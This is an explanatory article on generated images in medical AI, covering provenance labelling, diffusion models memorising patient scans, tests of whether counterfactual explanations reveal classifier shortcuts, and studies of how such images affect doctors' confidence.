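The maker of an explainer knows which images are generated and has no reason to hide it, so marking them takes very little effort. The usual problem is that the label gets lost later. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, don't count a synthetic image in a teaching simulation as misinformation, because the harm comes from presenting such an image as genuine.

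Suppose the dermatologist wants to keep one of the artificial melanomas in the patient's file. If the explainer saves it as a DICOM file with the synthetic-data attribute set to YES, the hospital's archive can keep it apart from the patient's own photographs, provided the archive's software reads the attribute. If the doctor pastes a screenshot into a letter instead, the attribute is lost. Readers then depend mostly on the words inside the image to know it is artificial, since few will check for a watermark. Without those words, a colleague might think the picture shows a second lesion on the same patient.

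A year later, a lecturer copies the picture from the letter into a teaching set and crops out the words to tidy it. The label "melanoma", which was only the classifier's output, now looks like a doctor's diagnosis. The best safeguard is a rule that every picture needs its original file and a record of how the diagnosis was made. Luo and colleagues propose something similar for journals, which would require raw images, check their metadata and flag any whose provenance is missing. Missing metadata can't prove that an image is generated, because ordinary export also removes it from real photographs, but it does give the lecturer a reason to trace the picture's source. The collection's software could also check for the watermark, if the explainer's maker has supplied a way to read it.

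Then a research team combines the teaching set with thousands of other images to train a new classifier. Nobody looks at each picture, so the safeguards have to be automatic. The team can search for DICOM attributes and watermarks, then run a forensic detector on the rest. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 95% of real images and 95% of generated ones, and 100 of the 10,000 images it checks are generated. The team would remove 95 generated images and 495 real ones. A training set can probably spare those real images, unless most of them come from one scanner or show one rare disease. The same error rate would be unacceptable for images in a patient's file.

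If the artificial melanoma enters the training set undetected, the new classifier learns the old one's prediction as though a biopsy had confirmed it. A counterfactual could also make the new classifier look better than it is, if the altered copy is in the training set and the patient's original is in the test set. A search for near-duplicates can find such pairs.

Some teams add generated images to a training set on purpose, usually for rare diseases. They need watermarks to keep count of these images, but if a watermark appears mostly in one class, the new classifier might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

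### Generated images that copy a real patient

A picture can be correctly labelled "generated" and still show a real person, because generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on knee and brain MRI, CT of the heart's arteries, and X-rays. Each model generated as many images as it had trained on. On average, the researchers found copies of 37.2% of the training images and classified 68.7% of the generated images as copies.

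The researchers used a nearest-neighbour check to find generated images that copied training images. They converted every image into an embedding with a neural network trained to give similar embeddings to flipped, rotated or slightly recoloured versions of the same image. For each training image, they found the most similar generated image and the most similar real image from a held-out set. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of training images exceeded with their held-out match, and counted any generated match above it as a copy. When a person labelled 100 pairs of X-rays, the check's results matched the person's labels for 83% of the copies and 94% of the new images.

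The threshold is less reliable for the knee and heart scans because there were about four times as many generated images as held-out ones, and a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. This problem doesn't affect the brain scans and X-rays, where the two sets were the same size. The models had still memorised between 25% and 33% of the training images in those cases, far above 5%.

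Training a diffusion model on more images makes it less likely to copy them, but no single dataset size is safe. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that diffusion models switched from copying to generating new images at around 5,000 training images. Dar and colleagues trained an X-ray model on 10,000 images, and it still memorised about a third of them. They found that smaller models and more varied training images reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. A GAN trained on the same X-rays produced essentially no copies, though its images were slightly less convincing.

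Rare diseases are a particular concern. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that generators are more likely to memorise classes with few examples. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* similarly reports that generated tumours resembled the training data more closely than the healthy anatomy around them did. An explainer is therefore most likely to reveal a real patient where the archive has the fewest examples to retrieve, and this scarcity is one of the main reasons for using a generator.

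Whether a check finds a copied image depends on how it measures similarity. Comparing pixels can miss a copy that has been shifted slightly, and general-purpose embeddings can fail to capture the fine anatomy that identifies a person. Scardace and colleagues trained an embedding for brain MRI that responds to anatomical structure but tolerates small shifts and changes in brightness. It detected copies much more accurately than existing measures, but it would need separate testing on other parts of the body.

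*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) found no earlier study that had measured memorisation for skin lesions. It calibrated a filter on real lesions photographed more than once, using two photographs of the same lesion as a stand-in for an image and its copy. At a similarity threshold of 0.97, 96% of the pairs the filter flagged showed the same lesion, but it found only 10% of all same-lesion pairs. At 0.90, it found every same-lesion pair in the sample, but more than 99% of the pairs it flagged showed different lesions. The stricter threshold removed 7 of 275,472 generated images and the looser one removed 36,929, but neither count measures how many images were copies.

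Kumarasinghe and colleagues also found that the most widely used quality score for generators was best for the settings whose images were closest to the training photographs. A builder who chooses a generator by that score alone may be choosing the one that copies most.

Counterfactuals need a different rule because each one is meant to be a near-copy of a patient's scan. Marking it as synthetic may lead a lecturer to think that no consent is needed, although it still shows most of the patient's scan. For exemplars, the explainer can run a nearest-neighbour check before showing an image and discard any that is too close to a training image. A hospital that buys the software may not have the training images, in which case only the supplier can run the check.

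## Checking whether a generated example reflects the model's reasoning

Watermarks and records can establish where a picture came from, but not whether it shows what the classifier relied on. A counterfactual can be realistic, close to the original and valid, and still point the doctor to the wrong feature.

### A ruler in the photograph

Suppose a classifier scores lesions for melanoma using only two features. An irregular border adds 0.2 to the score and a ruler next to the lesion adds 0.8. The classifier answers "melanoma" when the total is above 0.5. The ruler is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Dermatologists may be more likely to measure lesions that worry them, so rulers would appear more often beside melanomas.

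The generator learned from the same photographs, in which irregular borders and rulers usually appear together. To produce a version that the classifier labels "mole", the generator smooths the border and also removes the ruler. The score falls from 1.0 to 0, and the result looks like an ordinary photograph of a mole. A doctor who expects borders to matter will probably conclude that the border decided the diagnosis, but changing the two features separately leads to a different conclusion.

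| Border | Ruler | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Present | 1.0 | Melanoma |
| Smoothed | Present | 0.8 | Melanoma |
| Irregular | Removed | 0.2 | Mole |
| Smoothed | Removed | 0 | Mole |

Removing the ruler alone changes the label, while smoothing the border alone does not. A picture with the irregular border and no ruler would also have been closer to the original, but the search could not find it because the generator never produced it.

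Testing only one change at a time can also mislead. If the border and the ruler each added 0.6, removing either would leave 0.6 and the label unchanged, even though the classifier relied on both. An auditor should therefore also test the changes together and record the scores as well as the labels.

### Enlarged hearts in RoentMod's X-rays

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray, and used it to look for shortcuts in four published classifiers. If adding a hernia raises a classifier's score for pneumonia, the classifier may be treating any sign of illness as a sign of pneumonia.

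The researchers first had a radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 of the edited X-rays without knowing what the tool had tried to add. About 93% looked realistic. But when the tool had been asked to add something other than cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 35% to 50% of the images showed cardiomegaly too. For pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) the figure was 92%, which makes medical sense because a failing heart often causes edema. Adding a hernia, however, should not enlarge the heart. If a classifier's cardiomegaly score rises on such an image, the classifier may be correctly detecting an enlarged heart that the tool added.

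To guard against this, Cooke and colleagues dropped two of the eight diseases, emphysema and lung nodules, which the tool often failed to add. They also removed images that looked unrealistic or showed a disease outside the eight, though this rule kept images with an unrequested enlarged heart. Finally, they compared the classifiers' scores with how often the readers had seen each disease in the edited images.

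Using the median change in a classifier's score is another safeguard. If a classifier responded only to hearts that were really enlarged, and fewer than half the images contained one, the median would hardly move. Many of the measured changes were large. When a lung mass was added, the classifier Ark+'s scores for every other disease rose by 20 to 58 percentile points, and the classifier ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75. The edema result is less certain, because the readers often disagreed about edema and the tool also tended to add it without being asked. A heart enlarged too slightly for a radiologist to report could also raise a score.

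The researchers also mapped which parts of the image drove the scores. For one classifier, the maps highlighted the disease the tool had added rather than the area where the predicted disease would be. That suggests a shortcut, since the maps for a classifier that had correctly detected an enlarged heart should have highlighted the heart. However, the maps cover only the pairs with the largest and smallest changes, and Cooke and colleagues cite evidence that such maps can be unreliable.

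Finally, they trained a new classifier on both real and edited X-rays. They labelled the edited images using the readers' findings, to allow for unrequested diseases. If 40% of the hernia images showed an enlarged heart, each would get a cardiomegaly label of 0.4. On held-out images from the same hospital, the AUC for edema was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained only on real images from that hospital. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the AUC improved for five of the six diseases. This supports the shortcut explanation, but the extra images may have helped for other reasons. The new classifier also tended to miss a disease when another was present, probably because each edited image was meant to show only one.

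### Other ways a realistic picture misleads

The generator may be unable to draw a feature that the classifier relies on, such as fine texture, in which case its examples cannot reveal that reliance. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild images using only the features that a classifier computes just before its decision. This worked for small pictures of digits and clothes, but larger images came out blurred or artificial, and the researchers had to supply fine detail from earlier stages of the classifier.

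A generator can also make nearly the same change to every image. Kelly and colleagues compared the counterfactuals for different patients and found that those from a GAN were far more alike than the original scans. This suggests that the GAN had learned one pattern that reversed the label and applied it to everyone. A builder can run the same check in minutes. If the counterfactuals hardly vary between patients whose original images differ, the explanation probably depends little on the individual patient.

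Sometimes the label reverses only because the classifier's score dips or jumps over a small range of images for no meaningful reason. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) points out that this happens among realistic images too. A search for the smallest change that reverses the label tends to find these irregularities, and the result resembles an adversarial example that would pass a realism filter.

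The explainer may also describe a reconstruction instead of the original. Many methods compress the patient's photograph and rebuild it before making any edit, and the classifier may respond to what was lost on the way. *GRAIL*, a method for heart traces by Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), always reports this loss. For a single image, the equivalent calculation is

ρ = f(x) − f(x̂)

where f(x) is the classifier's score for the original and f(x̂) is its score for the unedited reconstruction. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9, its reconstruction 0.6 and the counterfactual 0.4. The score has fallen by 0.5 in total, but 0.3 of that came from the reconstruction. An explanation that credits the whole fall to the visible edit would overstate the effect of the edit by a factor of two and a half.

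Even a sound method can mislead if someone shows only its best results, so anyone judging an explainer needs to know the number of attempts as well as see the pictures that worked. For example, ACE, a method that Bender and colleagues tested in 2025, had a perfect score on a check of whether its reversals were genuine, but it had reversed only 3.4% of the decisions.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary classifier relies on, so researchers build classifiers whose shortcuts they know. They add a misleading feature to the training images, confirm that the classifier has learned to use it, and see whether the explainer finds it. The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues did this in three settings:

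- Portraits in which a mark resembling a copyright tag, in the bottom right corner, went with smiling.
- Artificial images in which the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background usually gave the same answer.
- Microscope images of tissue in which all the cancerous samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The paper that introduced SCE compares it with three existing explainers, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four use a diffusion model and guidance from the classifier. One measure is how often the counterfactual changes the feature that the classifier mainly relies on, as a percentage of how often it should.

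For the squares, the correct explanation was the background. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. DiME still reversed 32% of the decisions, so a reader would have seen many valid counterfactuals, none of which revealed the shortcut. On the tissue images, DiME reversed 93% of the decisions but scored 2%. The three existing methods did much better on the copyright tag, scoring between 70% and 87%, while SCE scored 82%.

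A score above 100% means that the explainer changes the main feature more often than it should, which is also a distortion. Bender and colleagues corrected for this in their October 2026 paper on DiDAE, the fast method described earlier. They use

exp(−|ln r|)

where r is the ratio of the actual rate to the correct one. The result is 1 when the rates match and 0.5 when the explainer changes the feature either twice or half as often as it should.

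Researchers can easily forget to check that the classifier has learned the planted shortcut. In the DiDAE paper's experiment with fireboats and lifeboats, a classifier trained on the full set of photographs classified at least 99.6% of held-out images correctly, so there was no harmful shortcut to repair. The researchers had to filter the training photographs by whether they contained a water jet to make the classifier depend on that feature.

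Planted shortcuts also tend to be simpler than natural ones. In another DiDAE experiment, each image contained several three-digit numbers, one of which the researchers had planted as a shortcut. Their method ranked that number and the correct one as the top two of about a thousand features, and every other feature scored zero. The results were less clear-cut with real photographs of railway cars. A feature that an automatic tool had named "tracks" actually meant a central view down a receding railway line, often with no car in the picture. Failure on a planted shortcut is a serious warning, but a method that succeeds may still fail on clinical images.

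### Changing one feature at a time

In the ruler example, the test was to change the border and leave the ruler alone, then do the reverse. DiDAE tries to isolate features like this automatically, so that hair colour and apparent sex don't change together as they did in the blond-hair portraits discussed earlier.

Edits that change only one feature reverse fewer decisions. When DiDAE changed only the hair colour, the person's unchanged sex still counted towards the original label, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. On these portraits, DiDAE produced a reversal that also held in a second classifier for 59% of the images, compared with 97% for SCE. DiDAE's figure is lower partly because the classifier uses both features. A builder who picks the explainer with the most reversals may therefore pick one that changes several features at once.

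Checking that the intended feature changed is not enough, because other features may have changed too. DiDAE measures the intended feature again in the finished picture, but many of its "tracks" edits rearranged the whole scene. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' setting for pigmentation altered another sign of melanoma even more than it altered pigmentation. A better test is to measure every feature that could plausibly matter, before and after the edit, and to discard or separately report any picture in which another feature also changed.

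Sometimes an auditor can make the change without a generator. For example, they can crop a ruler out of a photograph, or cover it with a patch of nearby skin, and run the classifier again. The patch leaves an artificial edge that could itself change the score, so the auditor should also patch an equal area elsewhere in the photograph. If the score falls only when the patch covers the ruler, the edge did not cause the drop.

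### Trying the flip on a second model

An accidental reversal often depends on the exact numerical settings of one classifier. To detect these reversals, Bender and colleagues (2025) trained a second classifier to imitate the first, starting from different random settings, and counted how many reversals also occurred in the copy.

| Method | Portraits with tag: decisions reversed | Of those, reversed in the copy | Tissue: decisions reversed | Of those, reversed in the copy |
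|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 29.2% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 53.0% | 100% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all attempts that produced a reversal in both models. On the portraits, DiME falls from 88.5% to 11%, while SCE stays at 94%. On the tissue images, the gap is much smaller, with 53% for SCE, 46.5% for FastDiME and 41% for DiME.

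The comparison favours SCE by design, because SCE searches with a smoothed imitation of the classifier to avoid accidental reversals, and the test then uses another imitation of the same classifier. The smoothing seems to matter, since without it SCE reversed only 2% of decisions on the artificial squares.

The second model has to imitate the classifier being examined. If an auditor instead used an unrelated melanoma classifier trained on photographs without rulers, removing the ruler would not change its answer, and the test would reject a faithful explanation.

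A reversal that transfers can still be meaningless because, as Bender and colleagues warn in the DiDAE paper, some patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. They suspect this explains part of SCE's high score on the blond portraits, where SCE often added the masks and textures mentioned earlier. They therefore treat the transfer test as necessary but not sufficient.

Chowdhury and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no second model. They blurred each counterfactual slightly and ran the classifier again, on the theory that blurring destroys invisible adversarial changes but leaves meaningful ones. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that received the intended label before and after blurring. PGD is a standard way of making adversarial examples, and Mirror-CFE is the researchers' own method.

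| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 → 74 | 100 → 88 | 99 → 99 |
| ExpGAN | 100 → 61 | 99 → 82 | 60 → 50 |
| C3LT | 100 → 79 | 100 → 87 | 99 → 99 |
| Mirror-CFE, smallest change | 100 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |

On the digits, PGD lost less after blurring than ExpGAN, even though PGD makes adversarial examples and ExpGAN's images clearly resembled the intended digit. On the blood cells, the only medical images in the table, PGD lost nothing. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that Mirror-CFE's smallest change to a blood cell was adversarial in the example they show, although 99% of such images kept their label after blurring. A small fall after blurring is therefore weak evidence that a method avoids adversarial changes, though a large fall is still a reason for suspicion.

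### Randomising or swapping the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should change if the classifier changes. The most drastic test is to replace the classifier's learned settings with random numbers and run the explainer again. If the generated pictures remain much the same, they come from the generator or the data. Cooke and colleagues report that some widely used heatmaps, which colour the areas that influence a decision, stayed almost identical after researchers randomised the model this way.

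A milder test than randomizing the classifier suits counterfactuals better, because a random classifier may give the generator no usable guidance. The builder trains a second classifier on the same photographs with the rulers cropped out, confirms that it ignores rulers, and generates counterfactuals for the same patients with each classifier. If the ruler disappears from both sets, its removal comes from the generator. If it disappears only with the original classifier, that classifier probably relied on it.

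Some methods would fail this test by design. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) compare a set of images from healthy people with a set from patients and swap only the factors that distinguish the two. They present the method as less sensitive to the classifier's biases. That may help when illustrating a disease, but the method would produce the same picture for every classifier. If rulers were common in the patients' photographs and absent from those of healthy people, the method could remove a ruler even when the classifier ignored it.

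Swapping can also show how far a published result depends on one kind of classifier. Bender and colleagues (2025) repeated the copyright-tag experiment with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. SCE's reversal rate fell from 94% to 66.5%, and the share of reversals that transferred fell from 100% to 64%, though SCE was still the best method on the transfer measure.

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, note that counterfactuals often become invalid when developers retrain or update the model. A hospital that stores explanations with its records should therefore also store the version of the classifier, and after an update it should not reuse old pictures to explain new decisions.

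### Confirming the finding on real images

An auditor can test a suspected shortcut on real photographs, without relying on the generator. In the ruler example, the auditor would expect the classifier to label a mole beside a ruler as melanoma, because the ruler alone scores 0.8, and to miss a melanoma photographed without a ruler, which scores 0.2. The auditor can then collect real cases of both kinds and count the errors.

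Both papers by Bender and colleagues use a more elaborate version that tries to repair the classifier. A teacher, which may be a person or a more reliable classifier, looks at each counterfactual and decides whether the true feature changed or only the shortcut. If only the shortcut changed, the image goes into the training set with its original label. A picture of a melanoma without its ruler, for example, would keep the label "melanoma". After retraining, the researchers test the classifier on real images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, and calculate

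gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

which is the share of the errors that the repair removed. Counterfactuals that changed something irrelevant should produce little gain.

Bender and colleagues give this measure the most weight in the DiDAE paper. DiDAE removed 36% of the errors on the blond portraits and SCE removed 23%, although SCE had far more reversals that transferred. On the squares, SCE removed 91% and DiDAE 77%. On tissue, DiDAE removed 35% and SCE 22%, but DiDAE's result varied by about ten percentage points between runs and SCE was run only once.

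The fireboat experiment provides more specific evidence. If the classifier relied on water jets, as the explanation suggested, it should have done worst on images without one, and the repair should have helped most on those images. After the repair, accuracy on images without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on images with a jet rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

Testing on real images also shows how often a shortcut causes errors. The railway-car classifier responded to the view down the tracks, but it misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars photographed with tracks. A striking counterfactual might have suggested that the classifier was unusable.

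Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of repairing classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. Retraining on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective, though Bender helped develop that method. They also found that any test on real images depends on the cases the archive has fewest of, those that separate a shortcut from the true feature, such as moles beside rulers. Results based on so few cases are unreliable, so a hospital may need to take new photographs for testing.

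### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful explanation has to look realistic. Some require realism because a classifier has learned only from real images, so its output for an image unlike any of them may be unrelated to how it normally classifies. They also argue that the viewer has to recognise what changed, and a doctor cannot interpret a faint pattern of dots.

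The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues argues that the field has put too much emphasis on image quality, and that a poor image that clearly reveals the feature a classifier uses is more useful than a good one that doesn't. Unlike a photo editor, who wants a convincing picture, someone auditing a classifier wants to find its flaws.

Of the methods that Chowdhury and colleagues tested on digits in *Looking in the Mirror*, REVISE had the best realism score and made the smallest changes to the pixels, but the classifier gave the intended label to only 2% of its images. A method can score very well on realism and closeness to the original by hardly changing the image.

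However, one of Bender and colleagues' experiments shows that realism matters. When they removed the diffusion model that keeps SCE's images realistic, the share of reversals that transferred on the artificial squares fell from 96% to 41%, and the share of errors that retraining removed fell from 93% to 33%. They are therefore arguing against judging explanations by image quality, but they still rely on a generator to avoid accidental reversals.

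Kelly and colleagues drop the generator because they object to explaining one black box with another. If a generated picture reverses the classifier's decision, it may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images, or a flaw in the search. Their method takes its pixel values from a real image, so an auditor can trace every change to its source. If the values came from a ruler, for example, the auditor could see the ruler in the original photograph.

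They tested 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that the classifiers had labelled healthy or benign. Their method reversed 85% of the decisions on the brain scans within a fairly tight limit on visible change, and 67% of those on the skin photographs with a limit almost twice as loose. A GAN and a diffusion model reversed more of the skin decisions when larger changes were allowed. This comparison favours small changes, which the method is designed to make. Bender and colleagues refuse to use such scores because, they argue, many faint changes spread across an image score well without explaining anything.

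Methods without a generator can still produce unrealistic images. To find which pixels were enough for a diagnosis, Kelly and colleagues' software covers parts of the scan with a flat colour and runs the classifier again. The classifier has probably never seen a scan with most of its area blanked out. The method then transfers pixel values without their arrangement, so the patch may reverse the label by accident, as an adversarial example does. Because the method depends on an archive, it also can't show a pattern that no stored image contains. Kelly and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

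Much of the disagreement is about which images the explanation should cover. A smudge that reverses a diagnosis matters to someone checking the classifier, but it may do little to explain why the classifier labels ordinary photographs as it does. An auditor can use both generated images with such flaws and realistic ones, and treat any feature that appears in both as a stronger candidate for testing on real images.

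Mirror-CFE, Chowdhury and colleagues' method, is a compromise. It has a generator, but it chooses the counterfactual in the classifier's own features before drawing anything. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror and moves the image's features along

z(k) = z − 2kδŵ

where z is the list of features for the original image, δ is its distance from the boundary, and ŵ is the direction straight across the boundary. At k = 0.5 the image is on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is as far beyond it as it started in front. The generator draws the steps in between, so the viewer can watch the change develop.

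This also allows a direct check of faithfulness. The method sets a target score for each picture, and running the finished picture through the classifier shows whether it receives that score. Chowdhury and colleagues could measure this only for their own method, because the others in the comparison have no target score. A picture that receives its target score may still have the ruler problem, since a step straight across the decision boundary may change the border and the ruler together.

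### Audits by experts

The strongest evidence that generated examples can reveal something useful comes from studies in which experts reviewed many of them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five systems that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. Two were smartphone apps, and the other three were research systems or close copies of them.

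The researchers trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two photograph collections. They used an improved form of progressive exaggeration whose training discourages changes that don't affect the classifier's output. They made two versions of each photograph, one that the system classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these with each other, so any smoothing or colour shift that the generator adds to every image should appear in both and cancel out. This also reduces the problem of reconstruction, because neither image is the original.

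The team first removed pairs that failed to produce the intended labels or had visible flaws. Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of counterfactuals in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma and recorded every difference they saw.

Dermatologists use some of the differences themselves, such as darker pigmentation and irregular pigment patterns. Others were outside the lesion, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The method can reveal a change in colour balance, which a heatmap cannot show clearly because the change affects the whole picture.

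Having two dermatologists review the pictures independently makes it less likely that one person's expectations shaped the findings. Their review confirms what differs between the pictures, but not how much each difference affects the classifier's score. In the ruler example, the border and the ruler both raise the melanoma score, so a generator trained to make only relevant changes could still alter both. The dermatologists would record two differences but could not tell that one raised the score four times as much as the other.

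*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a broader study published in 2024 by Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, covers eight prediction tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier and then a generator guided by that classifier. Software picked out the visual features to which the classifier was most sensitive and changed them one at a time in a set of images. A panel from several disciplines then proposed explanations for each feature.

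Many of the features, including types of cataract and an enlarged heart, had been linked to disease by doctors long before the classifier existed. This is independent evidence that the procedure can recover real signs of disease, although a generator trained on medical images might also draw such signs without much help from the classifier.

Other features had nothing to do with disease. Underexposure in chest X-rays was associated with a prediction of "abnormal", and eye makeup with a prediction of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and are probably more likely to wear eye makeup, which would explain the second association. The panel needed people who understood how patients live and how hospitals take images, because knowledge of anatomy alone would not have suggested these explanations.

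Lang and colleagues say their method generates hypotheses and is not designed to show causes. Both hypotheses are easy to test without a generator. An auditor can darken a real X-ray and run the classifier again, or photograph the same people with and without makeup on the same day, when their haemoglobin will hardly have changed.

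## What generated examples do to the judgement of the people who see them

An auditor can spend weeks following up on a set of counterfactual images, but a doctor with a patient in the room has minutes to decide how much they should change the diagnosis. That depends on what the images can be evidence of.

### What an artificial melanoma is evidence of

Suppose the doctor has examined the lesion, has seen the classifier's answer, and now puts the probability of melanoma at 60%. The explainer then adds four convincing artificial melanomas. The rule for updating a probability is

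odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | melanoma) / P(evidence | no melanoma)

If the probability of melanoma is 60%, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. New evidence multiplies those odds by a fraction, which is how often the evidence would turn up with the disease divided by how often it would turn up without it. If the explainer produces a convincing melanoma every time the classifier answers "melanoma", whether or not the answer is right, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 60%. A real finding that is twice as likely with melanoma as without it would double the odds to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

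Exemplars can help by directing the doctor's attention. An artificial melanoma with a blue-whitish veil may prompt the doctor to look again at the patient's photograph and notice a faint veil there. This can justify raising the probability of melanoma, but the evidence is the veil on the patient's skin, and it counts only once. A doctor who had noticed it before settling on 60% learns nothing more from seeing a veil in four artificial images. Exemplars also make the search one-sided, because they remind the doctor of signs of melanoma but not of signs of a mole.

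The pictures can change the probability indirectly, through what they reveal about the classifier. Suppose the doctor would have said 30% without the classifier, and its answer raised this to 60%. If a counterfactual suggests that the classifier was responding to a ruler, and further tests confirm this, its answer is weak evidence and the doctor should return to about 30%.

The size of the change can also be informative. If, to use invented rates, a tiny alteration reverses 40% of wrong melanoma verdicts but only 20% of right ones, then seeing such a reversal halves the odds that the verdict is right and lowers the doctor's confidence in it from 60% to 43%. A developer would have to measure the real rates on lesions with known diagnoses, and might find that the classifier's own probability already provides the same information.

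Retrieved examples can have the same weakness. Software that retrieves only images sharing the classifier's label will find real melanomas for any lesion the classifier labels as melanoma. A search that ignores the label can return evidence against the classifier, because the most similar biopsied lesions may be moles. ABELE's count of neighbours in each class is not an independent check of this kind, because the classifier supplied every label in it.

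### The ABELE survey

Metta and colleagues tested ABELE's examples in an online survey of 156 people. In each of ten cases, participants first saw an unlabelled photograph with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw a photograph with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the examples. The classifier was right in every case except the sixth, for which the researchers chose a lesion it had misclassified. The examples for that case supported the wrong label. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

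Average confidence rose from 67.69% to 77.12%. It rose most on the misclassified lesion, where it started at 53.08%. The researchers report that rise as "+21.95%", but their results for each case show that it is in percentage points, so the relative increase was about 41%. The table below compares the average for the nine correctly classified cases with the misclassified one.

| | Nine correct cases | Wrong case | Difference |
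|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before the examples | 73.2 | 39.2 | 34.0 |
| Experts, after | 80.7 | 61.8 | 18.9 |
| Non-experts, before | 68.9 | 54.4 | 14.5 |
| Non-experts, after | 77.1 | 76.3 | 0.8 |

Before seeing the examples, both groups were less confident in the classifier's wrong answer than in its correct ones, as they should have been. Afterwards, this gap had shrunk by nearly half for experts and almost vanished for non-experts. This is the survey's most worrying result, though it rests on one lesion. A low first rating also leaves more room to rise, and non-experts' confidence rose almost as much (20.0 points) on the fourth case, where the classifier was right. The examples may therefore be no more persuasive when the classifier is wrong, but they did not stop people from becoming more confident in its wrong answer.

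The expert ratings probably come from very few people, perhaps five. About 40 participants had studied medicine or dermatology, but the overall averages are so close to the non-experts' that the experts can have supplied at most about a tenth of the confidence ratings. All twenty of the experts' published averages also end in an even decimal digit. Averages of five whole-number ratings always do, but for a larger group this would be roughly a one-in-a-million coincidence.

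Metta and colleagues also report that medical experts lost confidence after the classifier got the sixth case wrong. Their average was 78.0% in the first five cases, 56.2% in the sixth and 64.0% in the last four, while participants as a whole showed no significant fall. The 14-point drop from the first five cases to the last four seems to concern confidence in the explanations. The experts' average rating of the classifier's labels before seeing the examples fell by only about 6 points, from 76.0% to 69.6%. The last four cases were also different lesions, and experts' first ratings of correctly classified lesions ranged from 56% to 95%, so a harder set could have produced the whole fall. A second group that saw a correct answer in the sixth case would have settled whether the wrong answer caused it.

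In the diagnostic task, participants chose correctly 82.0% of the time. Those with medical training scored 91.3% and the others 78.7%, which the researchers take as a sign that the examples help. But no group did the task without examples or with retrieved cases, and people with medical training would probably do better anyway. Participants could also have picked the pair of images that looked most like the photograph without understanding the disease. The survey is good evidence that generated examples raise confidence, but it doesn't show whether they improve diagnosis.

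### Learning to predict the classifier

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled experiment with a different goal. They trained a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and a GAN to make counterfactuals for it, then recruited people online. Only eight of the 118 people whose answers they analysed had experience in health care. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw areas highlighted by LIME, and the third saw areas highlighted by LRP, which traces a decision back through a neural network to individual pixels. A slider faded each X-ray into its explanation.

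Each participant had to predict the classifier's decision on 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. The counterfactual group predicted its decisions far more accurately than either other group, by about one and a half standard deviations. They also gave better descriptions of what the classifier based its decisions on, which was cloudiness in the lungs. People who saw highlighted areas often named the spine, the abdomen or the armpits instead.

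The task may explain part of the advantage. A counterfactual always moves towards the opposite decision, so a participant who sees clouds appear can infer that the classifier labelled the original healthy. Highlighted areas give no such clue. The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding, because the direction of the change does not reveal the answer. The advantage was smaller for these descriptions (0.85 and 0.66 standard deviations).

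Participants' trust in the system did not match how well they understood it. The counterfactual group trusted the system more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group, even though the LIME group had predicted its decisions much worse than the counterfactual group. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

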